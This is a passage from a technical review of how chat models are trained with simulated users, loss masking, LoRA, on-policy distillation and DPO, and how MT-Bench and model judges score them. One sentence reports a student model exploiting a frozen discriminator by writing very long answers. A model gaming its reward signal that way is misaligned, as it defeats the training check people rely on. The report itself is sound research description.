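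Without profiles, the correlation between these scores and the workers' ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. The best profiles raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. Real students wrote about 16 words per message, while GPT-4o simulating students wrote 90 without a profile and 24 with one. A simulated tutoring conversation cost nine cents, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

These results are encouraging for comparing assistants but less so for inventing new users, because the profiles came from the conversations that the simulator was trying to reproduce. The correlations are also for averages over groups of conversations, and individual conversations are much less predictable. The study had 34 pairs of workers given the same maths problem and assistant, and in 35% of them only one worker got the right answer.

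A more recent method, CUE, learns to write the profiles. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) drew on about 170,000 conversations, mostly from customer service and similar tasks. An annotating model compared what each person wrote with what four prompted simulators would have written, and turned the differences into instructions. From these examples, CUE learned to represent a user as a list of numbers (an embedding) and translate it into instructions for any chat model. It can represent someone from a recorded conversation or generate a new embedding for an invented user. The chat model that plays the user needs no further training.

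Kantharuban and Mueller distinguish fidelity, meaning how human the simulated user seems, from outcome calibration, meaning whether an agent succeeds and fails as it does with people. They tested both against 483 recorded customer service conversations, in which the agent had succeeded with 61% of human customers. CUE made simulators harder to tell apart from people in every setting. Its effect on outcomes was mixed. This table shows how far the agent's success rate with invented users was from its rate with people, in percentage points:

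| Model playing the user | No profile | CUE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 12 |

On the same tasks, UserLM was 39 points off. It had been trained on people's chats with ChatGPT, which differ from customer service conversations. These figures support Kantharuban and Mueller's advice to check outcomes directly, because a simulator that sounds more human can still make a task harder or easier than people do. Kantharuban and Mueller did not train any agents against CUE, so its value for training them is unknown.

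### Effects on the assistants trained with them

For a developer of open models, the most important test is whether better simulated users lead to a better assistant. *KAUCUS* (Dhole, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-J, an early open model, to simulate users by training it on human messages from two public collections of conversations. One version of the simulator received a passage from a search index before each message, to give it something new to talk about. Another started from a conversation summary or a passage of ordinary text. Both additions made the simulator's vocabulary more varied.

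Dhole then trained assistants on the simulated conversations. Automated judges preferred them to an assistant trained on 8,000 of the original conversations. Among the new assistants, the judges preferred those whose simulators had used outside text. No people judged the results. The simulated data was also larger, so the new assistants may have benefited simply from more examples. The basic simulator and an assistant, for example, added five messages each to each of the 8,000 conversations.

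*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes a better-controlled experiment. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. Two judge models scored each conversation, and the assistant learned to write replies that earned higher scores. One simulator was a prompted Qwen2.5-14B, and another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat.

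The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. Each person chose the better reply at every turn, for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the original assistant, which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the prompted simulator.

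Tests on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, gave similar results. The original assistant met 51.1% of the items on the graders' checklists. Training with the basic prompted simulator raised this to 53.6%. Adding real opening messages and random personality descriptions raised it to 57.7%, and using the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 61.5%. A larger prompted simulator brought no significant further gain, but a larger fine-tuned one raised the figure to 64.8%. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

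The cause became clearer when the researchers paired the assistants with simulators they had not trained with. With the basic prompted simulator, the two assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, one assistant scored 82.5, but the one that had trained with the prompted simulator fell to 72.9 because it had adapted to an unusually cooperative user.

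This is the strongest evidence that human data makes a simulator more useful, because real people chose the winner. But the assistant was small, and people judged it only on writing tasks. WildBench also draws on WildChat, so it may favour the simulator trained on WildChat. The size of the benefit could also differ for a student that copies a teacher's replies, because it is exposed to the simulated user only through transcripts, whereas these assistants learned from scores.

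*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar approach with agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The simulator, built at Meta, first learned to predict people's messages. It then learned to write a private thought before each message, using ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which users explain why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning taught it 13 habits of real users, such as keeping their criteria to themselves, changing the requirements bit by bit and not answering the agent's questions.

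The 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS scored 94.0 out of 100 on RealUserSim, which compares simulated conversations with real ones. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. Much of MIMESIS's advantage came from how quickly its simulated users revealed information.

Phan and colleagues also report that, on customer service tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82% to 84% of users played by leading commercial models. With purpose-built simulators, its success rate was within about ten percentage points of its rate with real users. Zhou and colleagues found the same 63.6% rate with human customers. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from that study, and the agent there was based on a different model, the difference between agents may explain part of the gap.

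They then trained agents in simulated conversations and tested them with nine other simulators. Agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user scored 26.1 on average across eight sets of tasks, and those trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5. Adding coaching raised the MIMESIS score to 31.1. After a conversation, a coach model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and wrote a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gave more weight to the parts of the agent's reply that fitted the note. MIMESIS was a better training partner than GPT-5.5 under all nine test simulators, so the agents had learned more than how to handle one simulated user. The test didn't include real users, so the gain with them remains unmeasured.

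### The privacy of the people behind the data

Simulated conversations were partly meant to spare developers from using real people's chats. But training a user simulator requires those chats, and the simulator learns to reproduce the users' messages, which are more sensitive than the assistant's replies. *GroupGPT* (2026) notes that people routinely reveal too much in their messages.

Language models can memorise such details and repeat them. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) reports that Lee Luda, a chatbot from the company ScatterLab, gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. The paper also cites an estimate that at least 0.1% of the texts generated by GPT-2, an early language model, were verbatim copies from its training data.

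Kong and colleagues reply that their method is still more privacy-friendly than training directly on real conversations, and that it helps most where developers cannot invite users to take part, as in medicine. The privacy claim has some merit, because real messages train only the simulator, and anyone who receives the finished dataset sees invented ones. The team also compared the questions in about 19,000 of the real conversations with those in an equal number of Socratic's conversations. Only four questions matched exactly, of which three were greetings and the other was "what is the meaning of life?"

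That check makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it would miss a real person's name or phone number inside a new sentence. It also does not show what someone could extract from the simulator by deliberately prompting it. A developer can reduce these risks by keeping the simulator private and screening the transcripts before release. The medical example is most convincing when a general simulator starts from a medical question, because no patient's messages are needed. But such a simulator may not describe symptoms the way patients do, and training it on patients' messages would bring back the privacy risk.

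Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy in newer simulators that imitate individuals. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) warns that its descriptions of users' behaviour may retain sensitive information, and reports that they can help link separate conversations by the same person.

Another option is to ask permission. Chang and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and the removal of personal information. Their simulator improved after training on part of a collection of just 7,336 conversations with paid participants. But the participants were answering assigned questions, so their messages reveal less about how people behave when they bring their own problems to a chatbot.

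## Turning transcripts into a trained model

When developers train the student on a transcript, they give it the whole text but count errors only on the assistant's words, a practice known as loss masking. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the tokens of the transcript and $A$ the set of positions that belong to the assistant's replies. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{t \in A} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

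where $x_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$, including the user's messages and the earlier replies.

Take the dinner for six again, this time with a teacher that avoids the almond tart. With made-up token counts, the three turns contribute as follows:

| Part of the transcript | Tokens | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a menu, mentioning the nut allergy | 30 | No |
| Menu of soup and roast salmon | 160 | Yes |
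| Question about the oven | 12 | No |
| Cooking time | 40 | Yes |
| Request for a dessert that keeps overnight | 14 | No |
| Recipe for a dessert without nuts | 120 | Yes |

Of the 376 tokens, 320 count toward the training loss. The student model takes the other 56 as input when it predicts each reply, so they still affect what it learns. For example, training makes it more likely to suggest a nut-free dessert after a first message that mentions an allergy.

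Xu and colleagues adopted masking in Baize 1.5, following Vicuna's example. Ding and colleagues also used masking when they trained UltraLLaMA on UltraChat.

### Where a long conversation is cut

Longer texts need more memory during training, so developers set a maximum length. Baize's was 512 tokens in version 1 and 1,024 in version 2. Ding and colleagues split their conversations into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens. The average UltraChat conversation, at 1,467 tokens, fits into one piece, but the longest ones, from which a model can learn the most about staying consistent, have to be split.

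Suppose a cut falls just before the request for a dessert, and the teacher's reply recommends lemon mousse "since one of your guests can't eat nuts". Nothing earlier in the second piece mentions such a guest, so the student learns to invent dietary restrictions. If the reply leaves out the reason, the example is harmless but teaches only that lemon mousse is a dessert. Kong and colleagues repeat the previous reply at the start of each piece, but that would not help here because the allergy came up two turns earlier.

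Base models can now read much longer texts, but length limits are still common in training. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a Microsoft team capped prompts at 2,048 tokens and replies at 1,536.

### Training a small correction

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Xu and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A linear layer normally multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_0$. With LoRA, its output becomes

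$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, and Xu and colleagues set it to 8. Many of the matrices in LLaMA-7B are 4,096 by 4,096 and so contain 16.8 million weights. The corresponding $B$ and $A$ together contain $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ weights, 256 times fewer. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes $B$.

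The first 7-billion-parameter Baize had 17.9 million trainable parameters, about 0.25% of the total. Training took nine hours on a single A100 GPU. Version 1.5, with its longer replies, took 32 GPU-hours. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 128 A100s. LoRA explains only part of the difference, because their model was nearly twice as large and their dataset had many more and much longer conversations.

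LoRA can produce a weaker model than full fine-tuning when there is a lot to learn. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA with a rank of 32 trailed full fine-tuning by 13% on a mathematics test after training on a large collection of worked reasoning problems. A few tens of thousands of chat transcripts give the model less to learn.

### Continuing someone else's conversation

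In supervised fine-tuning on transcripts, the student learns to write every reply as a continuation of the teacher's earlier replies, but in use it has to continue from its own. Neither masking nor more memory can fix this weakness.

Suppose the student's first reply suggests salmon with walnut pesto, despite the allergy, and the user doesn't notice and asks how to toast the walnuts. A good teacher rarely makes that mistake, so the transcripts contain few examples of an assistant noticing and correcting one. The student is therefore more likely to explain how to toast walnuts than to withdraw its suggestion. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem within a single answer, where one badly chosen token can affect all the later ones.

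A simple calculation shows how quickly this could add up. Assume that:

- as long as the conversation is on track, each reply has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of going wrong
- after the first mistake, every later reply is wrong too.

The probability that reply number $t$ is wrong is then $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and the expected number of wrong replies in $T$ turns is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\bigr] \approx \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

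where the approximation holds when $\varepsilon T$ is small. A student that recovered at once from every mistake would make only $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the exact figures are:

| Turns | Wrong replies if the student always recovers | Wrong replies if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 7.8 |

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a similar worst-case result from imitation learning theory. If the penalty for each step is bounded, a small error rate $\varepsilon$ on the expert's examples can lead to a total penalty over $T$ steps that grows in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$.

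Mistakes usually do less harm in real conversations, because many don't affect later turns and users often object. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites an analysis in which users pushed back against 44% of assistants' outputs. But a correction only helps if the student model can use it, and cooperative simulated users give the student little practice at responding to corrections.

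The solution from imitation learning is to let the student act, then ask the expert what to do in the resulting situations. Song and Zheng note that this reduces the growth in errors if the expert can recover from the student's mistakes and the student can learn from the advice. Developers of chat models have adapted the idea in several ways, depending on what they can get from the teacher.

### Ranking the student's own answers

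Xu and colleagues had version 1.5 of Baize write four answers to each instruction in their Quora set. ChatGPT ranked the answers, and the team fine-tuned the model on the top-ranked answer to each instruction, adding a second pair of LoRA matrices to each layer. They called this self-distillation with feedback, and the resulting model was Baize version 2.

If the student has a 30% chance of answering a question well, at least one of four independent attempts will be good 76% of the time. A reliable judge can therefore pick training examples better than the student's usual work but still within its abilities. The method works with any closed model, since the judge only has to read and write text. Xu and colleagues report that the method was three times faster than standard reinforcement learning from human feedback.

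The method can't teach the student an answer that the student never produces, and its results depend on the judge's biases. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which they used for evaluation, strongly favoured longer answers and also favoured whichever came first. ChatGPT may have had similar biases when it ranked the training answers. The student was also trained on separate instructions, so it never had to continue a conversation after its own mistake during this training.

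### Zephyr and the use of worse answers

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) started from Mistral 7B, a stronger base model than LLaMA, and trained it on UltraChat. The first model often used capital letters incorrectly and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation in the data and filtered out unhelpful replies, which reduced the dataset from 1.47 million conversations to about 200,000.

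They then used UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts with answers from four different models and scores from GPT-4. For each prompt $x$, they took the highest-scoring answer as the winner $y_w$ and one of the other three at random as the loser $y_l$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

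Here $p_0$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from $p_0$. The loss falls when the winner's probability rises more than the loser's, relative to their starting values.

To find out which step helped, Tunstall and colleagues trained four versions for one epoch (one pass through the data) per step. GPT-4 then scored them out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of questions with one follow-up each:

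| Training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| UltraChat only | 6.64 |
| UltraChat, then fine-tuning on the winning answers | 6.19 |
| UltraChat, then DPO on winners and losers | 7.00 |
| DPO without UltraChat | 4.76 |

Training on the winning answers alone did not help, so the gain came from comparing them with worse ones. The conversations were also necessary, because a model trained only with DPO struggled to use the chat format. With three epochs of DPO, the final Zephyr scored 7.34, compared with 7.94 for GPT-3.5-turbo, the model that had written UltraChat. A training run took two to four hours on 16 A100s. Since GPT-4 provided both the preferences and the test scores, the benefit to human users may be smaller than the measured gain.

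Zephyr only partly addresses the mismatch. It learns which answers are worse, but other models wrote them, so they may not contain the mistakes Zephyr tends to make. In one of the team's hand-picked examples, a company spends $8,000 on software in its first year and half as much in its second. The version without DPO gave the total as $16,000. For a third year with spending halved again, it gave $8,000. Zephyr correctly answered $12,000 and $2,000, but then gave $12,000 as the total for all three years.

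### Letting the teacher score the student's text

On-policy distillation deals with the mismatch directly. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. ("On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training.) With $q$ for the teacher and $p_\theta$ for the student, the version that Agarwal and colleagues proposed minimises the average over the student's answers $y$ of

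$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D\bigl(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The teacher can thus show the student how to continue after a mistake.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their on-policy training method on T5, a family of small language models, with a teacher of 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. The students improved 2.1 times as much with this method as with ordinary distillation in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic.

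Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster's games, which rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves. In one example, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began the wrong reasoning but barely penalised the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from what came before.

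The method is also efficient, because the smaller model generates the text and the teacher only scores it. The post cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose 8-billion-parameter student started at 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), developers have used the technique for several recent open models, including Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5.

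These developers had access to their teachers' probabilities. To do the same, a customer of a closed model would need an API that returns the teacher's probability for each token in the student's text. OpenAI doesn't provide probabilities even for its leading models' own answers.

Even full access has limits in long conversations. Song and Zheng cite evidence that a teacher becomes less accurate as it continues from longer stretches of a student's work. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that small errors build up over several turns until the teacher's guidance is least reliable where the student most needs it. Its method lets the teacher take some turns early in training, then gradually reduces the teacher's share to zero. This worked better than ordinary on-policy distillation in three simulated environments, especially for the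 smallest student.

### Doing the same with text alone

Since late 2025, researchers have found ways to train students on their own answers using only text from the teacher. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a second model, the discriminator, learned to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's. The student received a higher reward the more its answers resembled the teacher's. Both models kept learning during training; when the team froze the discriminator instead, the student soon learned to exploit it and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

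GPT-4o scored the results. On held-out chat prompts, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student went from 50.0 to 50.6 with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and to 52.1 with the new method. The teacher scored 51.7. On Dolly, a different set of instructions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while the new method raised it to 50.4. The new method's gains are small but appeared for all five students and on all four test sets. The student trained with ordinary fine-tuning shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the one trained with the new method, despite scoring lower, which suggests that a student can imitate a teacher's style without matching its quality.

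A discriminator's score doesn't show what is wrong with an answer. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the teacher write a marking scheme for each problem. The teacher compared four of its own answers with eight attempts by the student and listed 4 to 12 criteria, such as factorising an expression correctly. It then checked each attempt against the list without seeing its own answers, and reinforcement learning trained the student to meet more of the criteria. With GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student improved from 24.2% to 65.0% on AIME 2024.

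Hong and colleagues also used an open teacher, so that they could compare this method with one that had access to the probabilities. These are the student's average scores on four mathematics competitions:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 17.3% |
| On-policy distillation with probabilities | 32.8% |
| On-policy distillation with marking schemes | 45.9% |

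The teacher's probabilities were a poor guide to whether an answer was correct, and tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Keeping them secret therefore protects less against distillation than one might expect. However, this result comes from mathematics problems with definite answers, which suit a checklist better than open conversation does. The method also requires many more calls to the teacher than collecting transcripts once.

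Another approach uses a second model to turn the closed teacher's text into probabilities. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the closed teacher comments on the student's work, and a model given these comments guides the student token by token.

A model can serve as its own teacher if the teaching copy has more information than the student. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) applies this to conversations in which the user accepts or rejects a proposal partway through. A frozen copy of the original model receives the complete task in a single prompt, while the student must piece it together from several turns. The copy's probabilities guide training on the student's final answer. The earlier replies stay in the conversation but do not count in the loss, so the student is trained to answer well whatever its earlier replies were.

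### Rewarding the whole conversation

In all these methods, the student learns from judgements of individual answers. A reply can look good on its own and still lead the conversation astray, for instance by guessing what the user wants when a question would have settled it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore reward a reply for what happens next. For a conversation $c$, a possible reply $a$ and a user with goal $g$, the reward is

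$$\mathrm{MR}(a \mid c, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\bigl[R(c, a, f \mid g)\bigr]$$

where $f$ is a continuation of the conversation with a simulated user, and $R$ scores the whole exchange. The score combines success at the task with a judge model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, and subtracts a penalty for length. Simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and cost.

The team used GPT-4o-mini to play the user and trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA. In one test, the user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The original model assumed the user also wanted to convert everything to lower case and drop common words. The user objected, but the model's final program was still wrong. The trained model asked about such choices first and got the program right.

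Across three kinds of task, the trained models did 18.5% better in relative terms than the strongest baseline, which was usually the original model told to ask questions. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. A judge model rated the conversations 46.3% more interactive.

Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write a document with one of the assistants over at least eight turns. People who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original, but some complained that it asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of clear questions without asking, down from 90%.

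These results are hard to reconcile with *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, in which training with a prompted simulator brought no measurable benefit to real users. Both studies asked people to write the same kinds of document, but Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, rewarded success at specific tasks and told the simulator to copy the style of the user's earlier messages. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. They didn't try a simulator trained on real users' messages, so their assistant might have improved further with one.

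In the later study, even the better simulator made the assistant's answers clearer and more specific, but not more accurate in mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning with simulated users therefore complements a strong teacher but does not replace one. Newer work, including Phan and colleagues' MIMESIS, focuses on using the simulator's reactions as feedback. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* trains the simulated user to evaluate each reply, so that its satisfaction can serve as the reward.

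## How much multi-turn conversation improves

Experiments in 2023 usually measured a student model's conversational skill with MT-Bench. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, with ten questions in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. The model answers each question and then its follow-up, GPT-4 scores each answer out of ten, and the final score is the average of all 160.

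### What the second turn tests

One question in the test asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and the follow-up asks the model to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Another asks how inflation, unemployment and other indicators are related, then asks for the same explanation "like I'm five". A model that ignored the first turn would fail both follow-ups. But two turns can't show whether a model remembers a detail after five turns. The follow-ups are also fixed in advance, so the user never reacts to a mistake. Half of the final score comes from first answers, which don't test multi-turn conversation.

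An experiment in the same paper suggests that the test may detect little. Zheng and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA-7B on ShareGPT conversations and another on only the first turn of each. The first copy scored 6.00 and the second 6.04, although the full conversations contained twice as much text. A third copy, trained on just 3,000 selected conversations with GPT-4, scored 5.95.

Perhaps LLaMA had already learned to handle follow-up questions during pretraining, or perhaps two turns are too few to show a difference. The replies in the first-turn dataset were also longer on average (473 tokens versus 373), and the judge may have favoured longer replies.

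### Simulated users against real ones

Kong and colleagues used MT-Bench to compare sources of conversations. They trained LLaMA-7B on 10,000 conversations from each source with the same settings, and also tested the students on Vicuna's 80 single-turn questions:

| Source of the conversations | Single-turn score | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Baize | 4.67 | 3.95 |
| UltraChat | 7.72 | 4.72 |
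| Socratic, free mode (PlatoLM) | 8.43 | 5.33 |
| Real users (ShareGPT, as in Vicuna) | 8.18 | 5.91 |

These are small models from 2023, and the comparison now matters mainly as history. By early 2025, leading models had near-perfect scores on MT-Bench.

The datasets had equal numbers of conversations, but a Baize conversation averaged 263 tokens and a Socratic one 2,183. The Baize student was therefore trained on about an eighth as much text. It also did badly on single questions, so its weakness was not specific to conversation. The amount of text can't explain UltraChat's result, though, because its conversations were longer than the real ones and its student still scored 1.2 points lower on MT-Bench.

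The lead of real conversations over Socratic's is less certain than the table suggests. When GPT-4 compared the two students' answers side by side, it preferred PlatoLM's 54 times and Vicuna's 37 times. Four human annotators made the same comparison and, on average, preferred each model 52 times. Kong and colleagues attribute the discrepancy with the table's scores to PlatoLM's very poor answers in maths and in extracting information from text. A score of 1 out of 10 lowers an average considerably but counts as only one loss in a side-by-side comparison.

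A second experiment isolated the effect of the follow-up questions by starting both kinds of simulated user from the same ShareGPT exchanges. On multi-turn questions, the student scored 5.65 with the trained simulator and 5.32 with a prompted ChatGPT. On single-turn questions, it scored 8.10 with the trained simulator and 8.24 with ChatGPT. The trained simulator had an advantage only when there was a second turn, as one would expect if lifelike follow-ups teach a model to converse.

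Other choices mattered more than the simulator, though. The student model that learned from the trained simulator scored 5.01 when ChatGPT had rewritten the opening questions to be more complex, and 5.57 with human-written questions from Dolly. The student's base model had an even larger effect. In a test with about 28,500 conversations, replacing LLaMA with Mistral as the student raised the average score from 5.85 to 6.48, while the same replacement in the simulator changed it by less than 0.1.

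Kong and colleagues also varied the amount of data. First-turn scores levelled off early, while second-turn scores kept rising as the dataset grew. This makes sense if a model needs only a few thousand examples to learn the format of a good answer but many more to learn how a conversation can develop.

A better teacher also helped. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the teacher raised the score from 5.93 to 6.07 with about 10,000 conversations, and from 6.07 to 6.15 with about 24,000. Training on about 10,000 GPT-4 conversations therefore produced the same score as training on about 24,000 from GPT-3.5, though GPT-4 was also the judge.

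### How far to trust the scores

Kong and colleagues report each MT-Bench score with a margin of about 0.02 to 0.07. This is the spread over five rounds of judging, so it covers the judge's inconsistency but not chance variation in training or in the choice of the 80 questions. Their results suggest that the real uncertainty is larger. The student trained with ShareGPT seeds scored 5.65 with 10,000 conversations but only 5.49 with 27,431. At the larger size, the student trained on free-mode conversations overtook it with 5.61.

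The correlation of 0.85 between the human-likeness of the questions and the second-turn score is also uncertain, because it rests on only eight datasets. Fisher's transformation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.97. Even this interval is too narrow, because it assumes the datasets are independent, and Socratic produced four of them. The questions' topic diversity correlated slightly more strongly with the score (0.89), so human-likeness may not be what raised the scores.

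UltraChat's first reported success was weaker still. Ding and colleagues gave UltraLLaMA an average score of 9.023 and Vicuna 8.961, with standard deviations of 0.952 and 0.718. Their test had about 380 questions: Vicuna's 80 and another 300 that GPT-4 had written. If the two sets of scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.952^2 + 0.718^2}{380}} \approx 0.061$$

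The lead of 0.062 is therefore almost exactly one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much nearly a third of the time. Both models answered the same questions, so the true standard error may be smaller, but their scores would need a correlation of almost 0.8 for the lead to reach two standard errors.

The questions were also all single-turn. Ding and colleagues therefore introduced their dataset of 1.5 million conversations without testing multi-turn conversation, which they left for future work.

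Length bias, a preference for longer answers whatever their quality, is another problem for any comparison that uses a model as the judge. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and placed the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answers 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. This bias may have affected Ding and colleagues' results, because they used ChatGPT as the judge and UltraChat's replies were unusually long.

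The other problem arises when the judge and the teacher are related. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but they had too little data to be sure of the cause. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured student models whose training data came from the judge itself, from a model in the same family, or from one with an inheritance relationship to the judge. The paper describes this bias as harder to detect than those already known.

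In Ding and colleagues' evaluation, ChatGPT was both the teacher and the judge, so the scores may be biased towards the student trained on its replies. The gains from Kong and colleagues' GPT-4 teacher may be inflated in the same way. Their comparison of simulators is more reliable, because GPT-3.5 wrote the replies for both students and any bias should benefit them about equally.

Model judges are still useful. On MT-Bench's first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where both chose a winner, and the experts agreed with each other in 81%. But when the models being compared were close in quality, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to about 70%. Its judgments are good enough to show that the Baize student was worse than the others, but they are much less reliable for differences of a tenth of a point.

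### Follow-up questions that need the context

Real users often write messages that make little sense alone, such as "what about the second one?" In *Parrot*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to produce more of these. Like Kong and colleagues, they trained a LLaMA model on the users' side of ShareGPT and had it question ChatGPT. One conversation begins with a request for famous actors who started on Broadway. The simulated user picks a name from the reply, asks who she is, and later asks how "she" did at the Academy Awards. When ChatGPT is prompted to play the user and given the same opening, it says how cool it is that so many stars began on Broadway, then says much the same in its next two messages.

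Parrot's 40,000 conversations averaged 8.7 turns, and GPT-4 judged that an average of 3.4 questions in each depended on the context. The average was 1.5 for UltraChat, 1.8 for Baize and 4.6 for ShareGPT. As a share of turns, this is about 39% for Parrot, the same as for Baize and close to UltraChat's 38%, but well below ShareGPT's 69%. By this measure, Parrot's conversations contain more context-dependent questions than UltraChat's and Baize's mainly because they are longer.

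To test longer conversations, Sun and colleagues had annotators add six more questions to each MT-Bench item. The extended test is called MT-Bench++. They then trained students on the same Parrot conversations, cut off after different numbers of turns:

| Test | First turn only | Three turns | Five turns | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2 turns) | 6.59 | 6.49 | 6.66 | 6.81 |
| MT-Bench++ (8 turns) | 5.90 | 6.14 | 6.32 | 6.56 |

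This is the clearest evidence among the early studies that multi-turn training data helps. Longer conversations also gave the student more text, which could account for part of the gain. But extra text should help on both tests, and the gain was three times as large on the longer one (0.66 against 0.22). The result also helps explain why complete conversations brought Vicuna no benefit on MT-Bench, because a test with a single follow-up misses most of the effect.

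The trained question-asker itself added less. Starting from the same first questions, its conversations beat UltraChat's by 0.24 on MT-Bench and 0.19 on MT-Bench++, and ShareGPT's by 0.23 and 0.08. (The paper's text gives these gains as ten times larger than its table does.)

Sun and colleagues got a larger gain by also showing the student what to avoid. They chose 10,000 questions that depended on the context and had ChatGPT write three bad answers to each. The first ignored the conversation, the second guessed what a word such as "it" referred to, and the third relied on the wrong part of the conversation. Training on pairs of good and bad answers with DPO, the method used for Zephyr, raised the second-turn score on MT-Bench from 6.46 to 6.90, while the first-turn score barely changed, from 7.15 to 7.18. ChatGPT, the teacher, scored 7.81 on the second turn.

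### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Each message in MT-Bench++ still asks for something the model can deliver at once, whereas people often start with a vague request and add requirements later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces they call shards.

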